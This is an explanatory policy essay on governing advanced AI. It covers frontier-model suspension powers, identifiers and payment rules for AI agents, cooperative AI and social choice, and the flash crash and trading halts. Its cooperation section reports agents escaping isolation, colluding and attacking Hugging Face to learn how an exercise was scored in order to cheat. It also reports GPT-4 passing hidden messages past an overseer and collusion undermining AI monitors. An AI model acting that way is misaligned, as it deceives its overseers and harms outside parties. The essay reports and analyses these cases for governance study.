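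Safeguards on chips would be harder to maintain than safeguards on plutonium, because the computation needed for a capable model has changed far more than the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. A trained model, unlike a bomb, can also be copied and run anywhere, so inspectors would have to discover a forbidden training run before it finished. Agreement might be harder to reach too. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and promised the others help with civilian nuclear power, but China is unlikely to accept inspections that leave American developers free to continue.

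### The power to suspend a model

No federal law requires an American developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created only voluntary reviews of frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes. California, New York and Illinois require safety disclosures and incident reports. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), Illinois will also require annual audits from 2028. The European Commission can go further and demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, but only in the EU market.

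The most detailed American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The danger must be an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a specified way, for instance by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. The procedure has several stages:

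1. The secretary issues a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the secretary has to justify the order.
3. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding that the danger remains.
4. A federal court in Washington can review the final order, but generally not a provisional one before then.

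The bill has two useful features that sales restrictions lack. It covers internal use, so an order could interrupt recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory. An order would also normally apply to later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so a developer could not simply transfer the dangerous abilities to a successor.

Its definition of a frontier model is much weaker. It covers only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later modifications. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer, so the secretary could not suspend them. Officials would have to review the threshold every two years in light of improvements in efficiency, but the bill allows them only to raise it. They would need the power to lower it for the law to keep up with those improvements.

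The bill also covers only single incidents. Gradual disempowerment may never involve one, so the secretary could not use this power to slow the handover of decisions, even if the handover reached most of the economy.

Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so one violation would cost it at most roughly 5% of its daily revenue. Wilful violations would be crimes, which would probably worry executives more than the fines.

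### Favouritism, tame inspectors and moving abroad

A government that can stop one developer can use that power to help its rivals. A provisional order could last a little over six weeks, which Amodei has called a very substantial delay for a leading company. A secretary could use such an order against a company that had offended the president, and it might expire before any judge saw it. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic makes this a practical concern. The bill requires written reasons and a report to Congress within three days, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also asks for protection against political favouritism. Quick court review of provisional orders would be a stronger safeguard.

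Private inspectors could be too lenient. Under the bill, the largest developers would each have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records. The verifier would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours. But because the developer is the customer, a verifier that finds too many problems may lose business. The bill also protects verifiers from most lawsuits. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry, and could lose their licence if models they had approved proved unsafe. Assigning verifiers at random would do more than these safeguards to remove the incentive to be lenient.

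Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined a broader licensing system, with federal charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years. A company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. This would spread power among more companies. But Congress would have to approve the charter of every company worth $1 billion or more, which would give those companies another reason to lobby it.

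Developers might also leave the country. A software company can move quite easily, but a frontier developer would need tens of thousands of chips abroad, where American export controls could still apply. Licences and chip controls therefore support each other. ChinaTalk adds that sales lost by American developers wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. The risk of displacement would grow if China or another country could supply enough chips of its own.

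The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in early December, and will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Trahan has outlined a stronger version that would preserve stricter state laws and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several rival proposals. One, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency exists.

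### Papers and bank accounts for AI agents

Identity and payment rules could act more directly on the handover of decisions. In Critch's Production Web scenario, automated companies pay one another in ways that human auditors can't follow. A government could require every agent that signs contracts or spends money to carry an identifier naming the person or company responsible for it. Payment companies would refuse agents without an identifier, and might require a person to approve large transfers.

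Parts of this system already exist. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) describes how such identifiers could work, and in 2025 Visa and Mastercard introduced ways for shops to recognise customers' agents. In Congress, the Stop Rogue AI Act would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would give verified agents access to major online platforms. Neither bill is law, and the easier access under Warner's could even speed up the handover.

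There are few card networks, but they have substitutes. When Visa, Mastercard and PayPal cut off WikiLeaks in 2010, the organisation turned to Bitcoin. An AI agent could also use its owner's password and look like a human customer. If transfers above $10,000 needed human approval, an agent could split a $50,000 payment into ten of $5,000, so the threshold would have to apply to the total of related payments.

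If a state refuses AI systems legal personhood, as Utah did in 2024, an agent can't own property or sign a contract in its own name, but it can still do both through a company. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American laws, a limited liability company could bind itself to follow a program's decisions and continue without any human members. To close this gap, governments would have to require every company to have a human owner or director, but that person could still approve whatever the software recommended.

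Control over payments also gives governments power over people. During the 2022 trucker protests, Canada's government used emergency powers to have banks freeze protesters' accounts. A federal court later ruled that invoking those powers had been unreasonable. A system that can disconnect any agent could similarly harm people who depend on agents for shopping, banking or work, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

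An identifier makes an agent's owner easier to sue and lets regulators attach conditions, such as a limit on what the agent may spend without approval. It doesn't by itself reduce the number of decisions that companies delegate. An insurer could still let an agent with a valid identifier reject claims that no employee has read, unless one of those conditions forbids it.

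## Can AI systems be made to cooperate, and to serve many people at once?

An identifier shows who is responsible for an AI agent, but it doesn't change how that agent deals with other agents. Researchers try to change this through two programmes: cooperative AI, for agents whose interests partly conflict, and multi-principal alignment, for systems that serve several people with different wishes.

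In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch describes two ways to prevent something like the Production Web. One is to give every agent a strong preference against pushing people aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure and make interactions between agents more cooperative. Critch considers both valuable and arguably necessary. Only the second is a process-level intervention, so experiments that change a group's rules are better evidence for it than experiments that change the group's members.

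### Four abilities and three failures

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, divide the subject into four parts, which they illustrate with self-driving cars:

- Understanding is knowing what others want, believe and can do. A car needs to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it.
- Communication includes warning the cars behind about debris on the road.
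- Commitment is making a promise that others can rely on. A driver may let another car cut in only if it will keep moving across and not stay in the lane.
- Institutions are the norms and rules around all the drivers, such as a congestion charge.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes three ways cooperation can fail. One is miscoordination, in which agents want the same thing but choose actions that don't fit together. The report's team trained one model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

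In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them and no worse for the others, as in wars and overfishing. In a 2024 simulation of eight countries, all five language models that Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested escalated in some way, even from a neutral start.

Collusion is cooperation between agents that should compete or check one another, as when pricing software learns to keep prices high. Abilities that prevent the first two failures can also make collusion easier.

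### How a mediator works

Better information doesn't help the two AI developers in the game described earlier, because each does better by rushing, whatever the other does. Both would be better off if they both took care, so they need a way to bind themselves to doing so.

A mediator is a trusted person or program that acts for anyone who asks it to. Suppose one announces the following plan:

1. Each developer may choose care or haste, or leave the choice to the mediator.
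2. If both leave it to the mediator, it chooses care for both.
3. If only one does, it chooses haste for that developer.

The table shows what one developer gets.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty | Rival uses the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Developer is hasty | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Developer uses the mediator | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A developer never gets less by using the mediator than by choosing haste, and it gets 3 instead of 2 if its rival uses the mediator too. If both use it, neither can gain by withdrawing. However, mutual haste is also stable, because a developer whose rival refuses the mediator gets 2 either way. Both developers also have to trust the mediator to follow its plan.

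A contract changes the payoffs directly. Suppose the developers agree that if only one of them is hasty, that developer pays the other 2.5. A developer facing a careful rival then gets 2.5 for haste and 3 for care. A developer facing a hasty rival gets 2 for haste and 3.5 for care. Any payment above 2 would make care the better choice in both cases. The money stays between the developers, but somebody still has to detect haste and enforce the payment.

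Mediators are harder to design for three participants. Suppose three companies can each put 1 unit into a safety project that doubles the money and divides it equally among them. If all three contribute, each ends up with 2. Now suppose only two of them use a mediator, which chooses whatever gives its members the most. It contributes for both, because they then get 1.33 each instead of 1. The third company also gets 1.33 and keeps its own unit, so it has 2.33, more than the 2 it would have if it joined.

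The mediator could refuse to contribute unless all three join. The third company would then get 1 by staying out and 2 by joining, but the other two would lose a third of a unit each if it stayed out anyway. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) ran into this problem when they trained a mediator only to maximise total welfare. Some agents refused to join, in some cases to exploit those that had. The researchers dealt with this by making the mediator take each agent's incentives into account.

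Software might be able to make commitments that people can't. Two programs could, in principle, read each other's code and cooperate only if each found that the other would do the same. Most work on such commitments is still theoretical, and a dishonest owner could show one program and run another.

### Experiments that change the agents

In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five language-model agents fish in a simulated lake. The lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave each month doubles before the next. Together they can catch 50 tonnes a month forever. If they take 75 in the first month, the remaining 25 grow to only 50, and the sustainable catch falls to 25.

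The researchers tested 15 models on this problem and on similar ones about grazing and pollution. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that even the best models preserved the resource in only 54% of runs. Agents did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. That prompt changes how the agents reason without changing the rules of the lake. The models are now more than two years old, so the failure rate is weak evidence about current ones.

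More capable models are not necessarily more cooperative. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado gave models 100 points to keep or put into a shared pool that doubled them. GPT-4o shared its points 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons step by step before answering, did so 20% of the time.

In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had twelve agents play a repeated donor game. In each round, a donor could see how its partner had treated others and chose how much to give, and the partner received double that amount. The richest half of the agents survived into the next generation, and new agents based their strategies on those of the survivors. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became richer than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which did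 better than groups of GPT-4o agents.

Vallinder and Hughes then let donors spend some of their own resources to reduce a partner's. This made the Claude groups even richer but didn't help the other two. A remedy for an agent-agnostic process should work no matter which agents take part, but whether this one worked depended on the model.

### Experiments that change the rules

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of rules. The researchers had the same six models play four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and told each model to maximise its own points. Then they changed the rules around the games. The models themselves proposed mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In the table, 0% is the result if every model acts selfishly and 100% is the result if every model cooperates.

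| Added rule | All six models equally common | After users switch to the most successful models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with long records of past behaviour | 23% | not measured |
| New partners each round, with short records | 32% | not measured |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract with payments | 80% | 100% |

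The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more points became more common. This competition eliminated the few cooperative agents when no rule was added, but with repetition, a mediator or a contract, it favoured cooperation by eliminating agents that cooperated badly.

These differences surprised the researchers, who had proved that full cooperation can be stable under repetition, mediators, contracts and long records. They had also noted that universal selfishness is stable under all four, so the theory couldn't predict which rule would work best. Reputation did poorly partly because the models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

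This is good evidence that rules can matter more than the character of the agents, at least in small games. But the computer enforced every contract perfectly, and the games had no bystanders whom a deal could harm. Real contracts, such as one on how insurers review claims, are much harder to word. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

### When people are in the group

AI can also help groups of people cooperate. In *Scaffolding Cooperation in Human Groups with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Kevin McKee and colleagues had people play a game for real money in a network, where each player could pay to benefit their neighbours. An AI planner recommended which connections to make or break. By the end, 77.7% of players cooperated, compared with 42.8% in networks whose connections never changed. The planner steered selfish players towards small groups of very cooperative players rather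 than isolating them.

People may cooperate less once they know their partner is a machine. Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with human or software partners. The software was better than people at getting its partners to cooperate, but only if those partners believed it was human. A rule that makes agents identify themselves could therefore reduce cooperation. The rule may still be worthwhile, since cooperation that depends on a lie can end as soon as people find out.

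The way people instruct a machine can also affect how honest they are. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12–16% were when they could set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. People who had to write explicit rules for the machine were honest much more often than those who set a goal, presumably because they would have had to spell out the lie. Companies that design these controls can therefore affect how honestly many customers behave.

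### One assistant, several masters

All these rules take it for granted that each agent knows whom it works for. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, classify delegation by the number of people and AI systems involved, with the people first:

| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One person or united institution | Single/single: a personal assistant | Single/multi: one owner's warehouse robots |
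| Several people or institutions | Multi/single: a town's shared planning system | Multi/multi: a market of competing agents |

They argue that single/single delegation to a powerful system is unlikely to last. Outsiders will want a share of the control, and the system's creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also earn money by selling copies, and other research groups have reason to build an equivalent.

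In their account, successful delegation requires that people understand what a system will do, can tell it what to do, and can regain control if that fails. Each becomes more complicated when several people are in charge. Serving many principals is a separate problem from serving one because their orders can conflict. If two members of a town council order the planning system to stop and three tell it to continue, neither perfect obedience nor perfect knowledge of what each member wants settles which order it should follow.

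Critch and Krueger leave open whether people need technical solutions in advance. On the optimistic view, people would use ordinary politics to work out how to share powerful systems, much as engineers agreed on the internet's basic protocols without a formal hierarchy. On the pessimistic view, AI would change the world faster than people could respond through politics. They recommend preparing for the second case, which is sensible because the research is a small expense compared with the harm a failure would do.

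### Three people and no majority ranking

Suppose the council asks its planning system to rank three projects according to the wishes of three residents.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Clinic | Library | Park |
| Ben | Library | Park | Clinic |
| Cleo | Park | Clinic | Library |

Ana and Cleo prefer the clinic to the library. Ana and Ben prefer the library to the park. But Ben and Cleo prefer the park to the clinic, so the majority preferences form a cycle, and no ranking can match all three preferences.

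The system could hold two votes in a row, but the order would decide the result. If the first vote is between the library and the park, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. If the first vote is between the clinic and the library, the clinic wins and then loses to the park. An AI that sets the order can therefore choose the winner while respecting every vote.

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a rule always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, follows any unanimous preference, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two. Such a rule always gives the same person their way.

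The three residents illustrate a central step of the proof. A decisive coalition is a set of participants who can settle a decision if they agree, whatever the others want. Suppose Ana and Ben form one. Both prefer the library to the park, so the rule ranks the library higher. If it also ranks the clinic above the park, Ana has prevailed alone against Ben and Cleo, who both prefer the park. If it doesn't, the clinic must rank below the library, and Ben has prevailed alone against Ana and Cleo, who both prefer the clinic. Either way, one member of the coalition gets their way on a choice against everyone else. The rest of the proof extends this power to every choice.

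### What each way out gives up

Fair decisions are still possible under Arrow's theorem, but every method must either give up one of the theorem's conditions or use more information than rankings contain.

AI developers already use a method that gives up a condition, often without having chosen it. In the usual training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from these comparisons to score answers, and the main model learns to get high scores. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people's values differ in ways that aren't recorded in the scoring model's data, the scores follow a Borda count, in which an answer gets one point each time a person ranks another answer below it.

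Suppose three people rank answers A, B, C in that order, and two rank them B, C, A. If each ranking gives an answer one point for every answer below it, A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2. B wins, although three of the five people prefer A to B. If the developer had left out C, A would have won 3 to 2. An answer that few people want can therefore change which of the others the model learns to give.

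The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) collects conditions under which such training provably violates properties that people want from a fair method. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice, the theory of group decisions, to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

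Some decisions are easier because the options have a natural order. Suppose three people want an agent's spending limit to be $100, $400 and $1,000. If the agent uses the average, $500, the third person can raise it to $1,833 by pretending to want $5,000. If it uses the middle value, $400, the same lie changes nothing. However, the middle value ignores how strongly anyone feels, and the method doesn't work for options with no natural order, such as a clinic, a library and a park.

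Bargaining methods do take account of how much each person gains. In this example, an AI system has to choose one of three plans for two people:

| Plan | First person's gain | Second person's gain | Sum | Product | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Y | 7 | 3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 4 |

Maximising the sum selects X and leaves the second person with very little. Maximising the smaller gain selects Z, which has a much lower total. The mathematician John Nash proposed maximising the product, which selects Y. Nash's method also does not require comparing one person's units with another's, because doubling all of one person's numbers doubles every product and leaves the choice unchanged.

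But the gains depend on what each person would have without a deal. If the second person could get 2 elsewhere, their gains would fall to −1, 1 and 2. They would reject X, and the products for Y and Z would be 7 and 8, so Nash's method would now select Z. The method gives more to people who have better alternatives. If automation destroys workers' bargaining power, an AI system that follows this method will give them less.

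Trials with the public have had some success. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for an AI model and vote on each other's suggestions. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and was about as capable. But the organisers left out proposals that divided the participants, so the trial avoided the hardest part of the problem, which is how to serve people who disagree.

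Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues (2024) dealt with disagreement more directly in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*. Their system wrote shared statements for small groups of British people who disagreed about politics. It predicted how each member would rank several drafts and combined the predictions with a voting rule. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the statements didn't commit anyone to act, and people may be less accommodating when money or power is at stake.

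### Cooperation against people

The main objection to cooperative AI is that its benefits go to those who take part. For instance, a mediator could help the two insurers jointly stop reading rejected claims, at their customers' expense. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their methods could support collusion.

Dafoe and colleagues add that some of the abilities that help agents cooperate also help them coerce. An agent that can make believable promises can also make believable threats, and understanding what others want also reveals their weaknesses. They still expect large and widely shared improvements in cooperation to do more good than harm, because the direct effect is to help those who cooperate, while equal gains in the ability to coerce tend to cancel out. They also argue that larger cooperative groups have historically tended to outdo smaller predatory ones.

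This answer depends on the benefits being "widely shared". If AI agents learn to cooperate with one another much better than people can cooperate with them, the benefits may stay among the agents and their owners. Roughly this happens in the Production Web scenario, where automated companies trade with one another until they no longer need anyone else.

Collusion would also undermine safety measures that use one AI system to check another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues in which GPT-4, now an old model, passed hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

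In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, AI agents cooperated against people's wishes on a far larger scale. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises, some of which were accidentally impossible to complete. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

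The agents organised themselves quickly. One handed out about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and others delegated parts of their work. They developed conventions for stopping or vetoing an action and for showing which agent was in charge of a shared tool. Some agents recruited others that had little left to lose for experiments that would probably make the recruits fail their own tasks. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

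They did so even though they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason was to learn how the exercise was scored, in order to cheat. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help "peers".

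These agents had all four abilities that cooperative AI tries to develop, and nobody had given them a mediator or a contract. The models in *CoopEval* mostly did not cooperate without one. The most likely explanation is that those models had conflicting goals, while the agents with impossible tasks were all looking for the same trick. Agents with a common goal can already collude, which weakens the argument that research on cooperation would create the danger. It also means that developers can't rely on agents being too selfish to work together.

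The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, and they relied heavily on AI agents that often made mistakes. OpenAI set the period they could study and could remove non-public information from the report. Most of the activity came from one unreleased OpenAI model, so the incident doesn't show how readily other companies' agents would do the same.

### Rules for groups of agents

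The simplest answer to collusion is to control how agents communicate. OpenAI intended to keep its agents apart, but its systems didn't enforce the separation. When agents have to communicate, a developer can automatically rephrase their messages, which keeps the meaning but may destroy a hidden code. Rephrasing may not always work, since researchers have found that watermarks, a similar hidden signal in text, survive it surprisingly well.

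Using several AI monitors provides less protection than it would if their mistakes were independent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with three wrong answers, random errors would match 33% of the time. The overlap was greatest among the most accurate models. Human reviewers and simple automatic checks make different mistakes, so they are useful additions even if they are individually weaker.

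A more ambitious proposal is to give agents a market with its own rules. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, suggest building such markets deliberately and controlling how much passes between them and the human economy, so that a failure among the agents is less likely to spread. Each person's agent might start with the same budget of a special currency, so that rich users couldn't simply outbid everyone else. This would help people with poor alternatives, who do badly in ordinary bargaining. But the proposal has not been tested, and companies would have reason to trade outside the market if its rules cost them money.

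Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested a simulated market of this kind in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where customers' agents searched for businesses and negotiated with the businesses' agents. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the number of options grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer.

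A business that had a person check each offer would lose most of its sales in such a market, however good its products were. Training customers' agents to compare offers more patiently would help only the customers who used those agents. The operator could instead collect offers for a fixed time and then show them together, which would remove the advantage of speed for every model.

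## What do automated markets show about rules for whole systems?

Stock exchanges have dealt with fast, competing programs for much longer than markets for AI agents have existed. The programs belong to many owners and mostly do what those owners want, yet together they have produced crashes and expensive races for speed that nobody intended. Exchanges and regulators have responded with rules that apply to every trader, and the exchanges' records are precise enough for economists to measure the results. Pricing software can cause a slower problem, in which prices stay too high.

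### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

American shares were already falling that day because of worries about Greek debt. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was down 1.78% by 2 p.m. and 4.35% by 2:40, according to two federal regulators, the SEC and CFTC (2010). The sudden part of the fall started in the E-mini, a futures contract traded in Chicago whose price follows that index. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) describes it using the regulators' final report and records of every trade.

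1. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of whatever amount the market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, took some of the first contracts. Arbitrageurs bought others and sold the matching shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.
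3. The fast traders then began reselling to one another. They passed 27,000 contracts around in about 14 seconds, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.
4. By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. The exchange told the SEC in a letter that sales of just 1,100 contracts had pushed the price down 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in half a second.
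5. The exchange's software stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when it resumed. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Shares in the consulting company Accenture, worth about $40 that afternoon, briefly sold for one cent. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

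The fund's selling rule makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But when fast traders resell the same contracts to one another, volume rises without any new buyers. The program sells 4,500 contracts after a minute in which 50,000 change hands, and 9,000 after a minute in which 100,000 do. The programs together left the market without buyers, even though they all followed their instructions.

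People still disagree about who started it. The regulators' final report blamed the fund's sale. CME, which runs the exchange, objected that the sale was only 1.3% of the day's volume (statement reposted by the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). Another suspect is Navinder Sarao, a British trader who placed about $200 million of sell orders and changed them thousands of times before cancelling them (Fortune, 2016). Sarao later admitted contributing to the imbalance, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

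Other explanations concern the market rather than a culprit. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash* (2019), suggest that trading between markets broke down. Arbitrageurs normally connect a seller in Chicago to buyers elsewhere (Menkveld 2017). Without them, the seller depends on local buyers. In the published version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the 16 most active fast traders behaved much as they had on previous days. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

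Neither suspect had done anything new. The regulators' *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) notes that the fund and others had made sales of similar size before. Sarao admitted manipulating prices on other days too. Removing either suspect might have prevented this crash, but would have left the market exposed to the next large seller. That is a good reason to change the market's rules as well as punish offenders.

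### Trading halts and price bands

During the five-second stop, the exchange blocked trades but still accepted orders, so buyers had time to return. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more short pauses like this, each ending in an auction. Prices rebounded afterward, but they might have done so without the pause.

American exchanges now halt trading in two ways. All share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, the market closes for the day. Each stock also has a price band around its average price over the last five minutes, often 5% either way, and trading in that stock pauses for five minutes if the price leaves the band.

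It is hard to measure whether halts help, because they happen when prices are already unstable. *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses* (Kasahara and Yamada, 2026) addresses this problem using data from Tokyo, where the exchange sets its price limits in yen. A limit of 30 yen, for example, allows a 1,000-yen share to move 3% but a 1,500-yen share only 2%, so the second is more likely to hit its limit for reasons unrelated to news about the company. Kasahara and Yamada used this difference to estimate that a pause reduced volatility over the next half-hour by about 31%. A simple comparison would have suggested that pauses increase volatility.

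Their records also show that pauses helped because traders used the time to place orders against the price movement. About 14% of the initial movement had reversed by the time trading resumed. The benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had recently lost value, especially when the whole market was falling. Most of the pauses in the study came at the morning opening, so it provides less evidence about midday crashes.

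Other results are less favourable. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that American pauses introduced after the flash crash helped traders work out the right price but made prices less stable afterwards. The study compared pauses with similar price movements from before the rule existed. Kasahara and Yamada object that markets had changed in other ways between the two periods. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) studied European halts in 2016 and found lower volatility but a wider gap between buying and selling prices. Halts in single shares therefore probably calm prices in many cases, but they may make trading more expensive.

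A halt in one market can also cause problems in another. During the 2010 flash crash, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other exchanges carried on. The regulators' preliminary report considers whether this sent sell orders to venues with even fewer buyers. On 24 August 2015, safeguards delayed the start of trading in many shares in New York. Funds that held those shares kept trading and fell sharply, which set off 1,278 halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. After the flash crash, CME Group (2010) asked for the same price limits across all the connected markets.

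### When an approaching halt speeds up selling

China introduced a market-wide halt in January 2016. A 5% fall in its main index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the day. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that the index fell 5% on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and that the fall reached 7% only seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index fell past both limits again, and the whole session lasted half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule that day.

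Economists call one possible cause the magnet effect. If the market is down 4% and trading will halt at 5%, an investor who may need cash by the evening has a reason to sell immediately, and each such sale brings the halt closer. Chen and colleagues show that prices can also fall faster without any panic. Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can't adjust their holdings while the market is closed, so they reduce them beforehand. Investors who are more pessimistic then have more influence on the price.

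China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders could see that a second, longer one was close. Something similar happened in America on 27 October 1997, when trading stopped for 30 minutes after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the fall had reached 550 points, which closed the market early. Regulators later moved the limits much further apart.

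Neither episode shows how far prices would have fallen without a halt. Evidence of a magnet effect in March 2020, when the American market stopped four times, is mixed. The exchanges' trade body, WFE, found the opposite, with traders holding back just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought the falls appeared to speed up as prices neared the limit. The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) adds data that support its model. The effect seems real in some markets, and its strength probably depends on where the limits are and how long the halt lasts. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a theoretical study, suggests that triggering a halt by volatility rather than by a known price would reduce the effect.

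South Korea's experience in 2026 shows that market-wide trading halts have limits even when they work. The Korea Times' *KOSPI slides nearly 6% amid profit-taking in chips* (2026) reports that the country's main share index, KOSPI, had set off 11 such halts in its history by late June 2026, five of them that year. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the tenth halt of the year came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the American midterm elections would slow the construction of AI data centres. A halt can give buyers time to arrive, but if investors have decided that shares are worth less, the fall will resume.

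### Removing the reward for speed

Between crashes, fast traders compete to react first to each change in price. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied brief differences between the price of the E-mini and that of a fund that follows the same index. The typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from each one hardly changed. Companies had spent heavily on speed, including about $300 million on a cable that saved three milliseconds between Chicago and the New York area, and the same profit went to whoever was fastest. A company that stopped investing would lose its share to a rival, and the race would continue.

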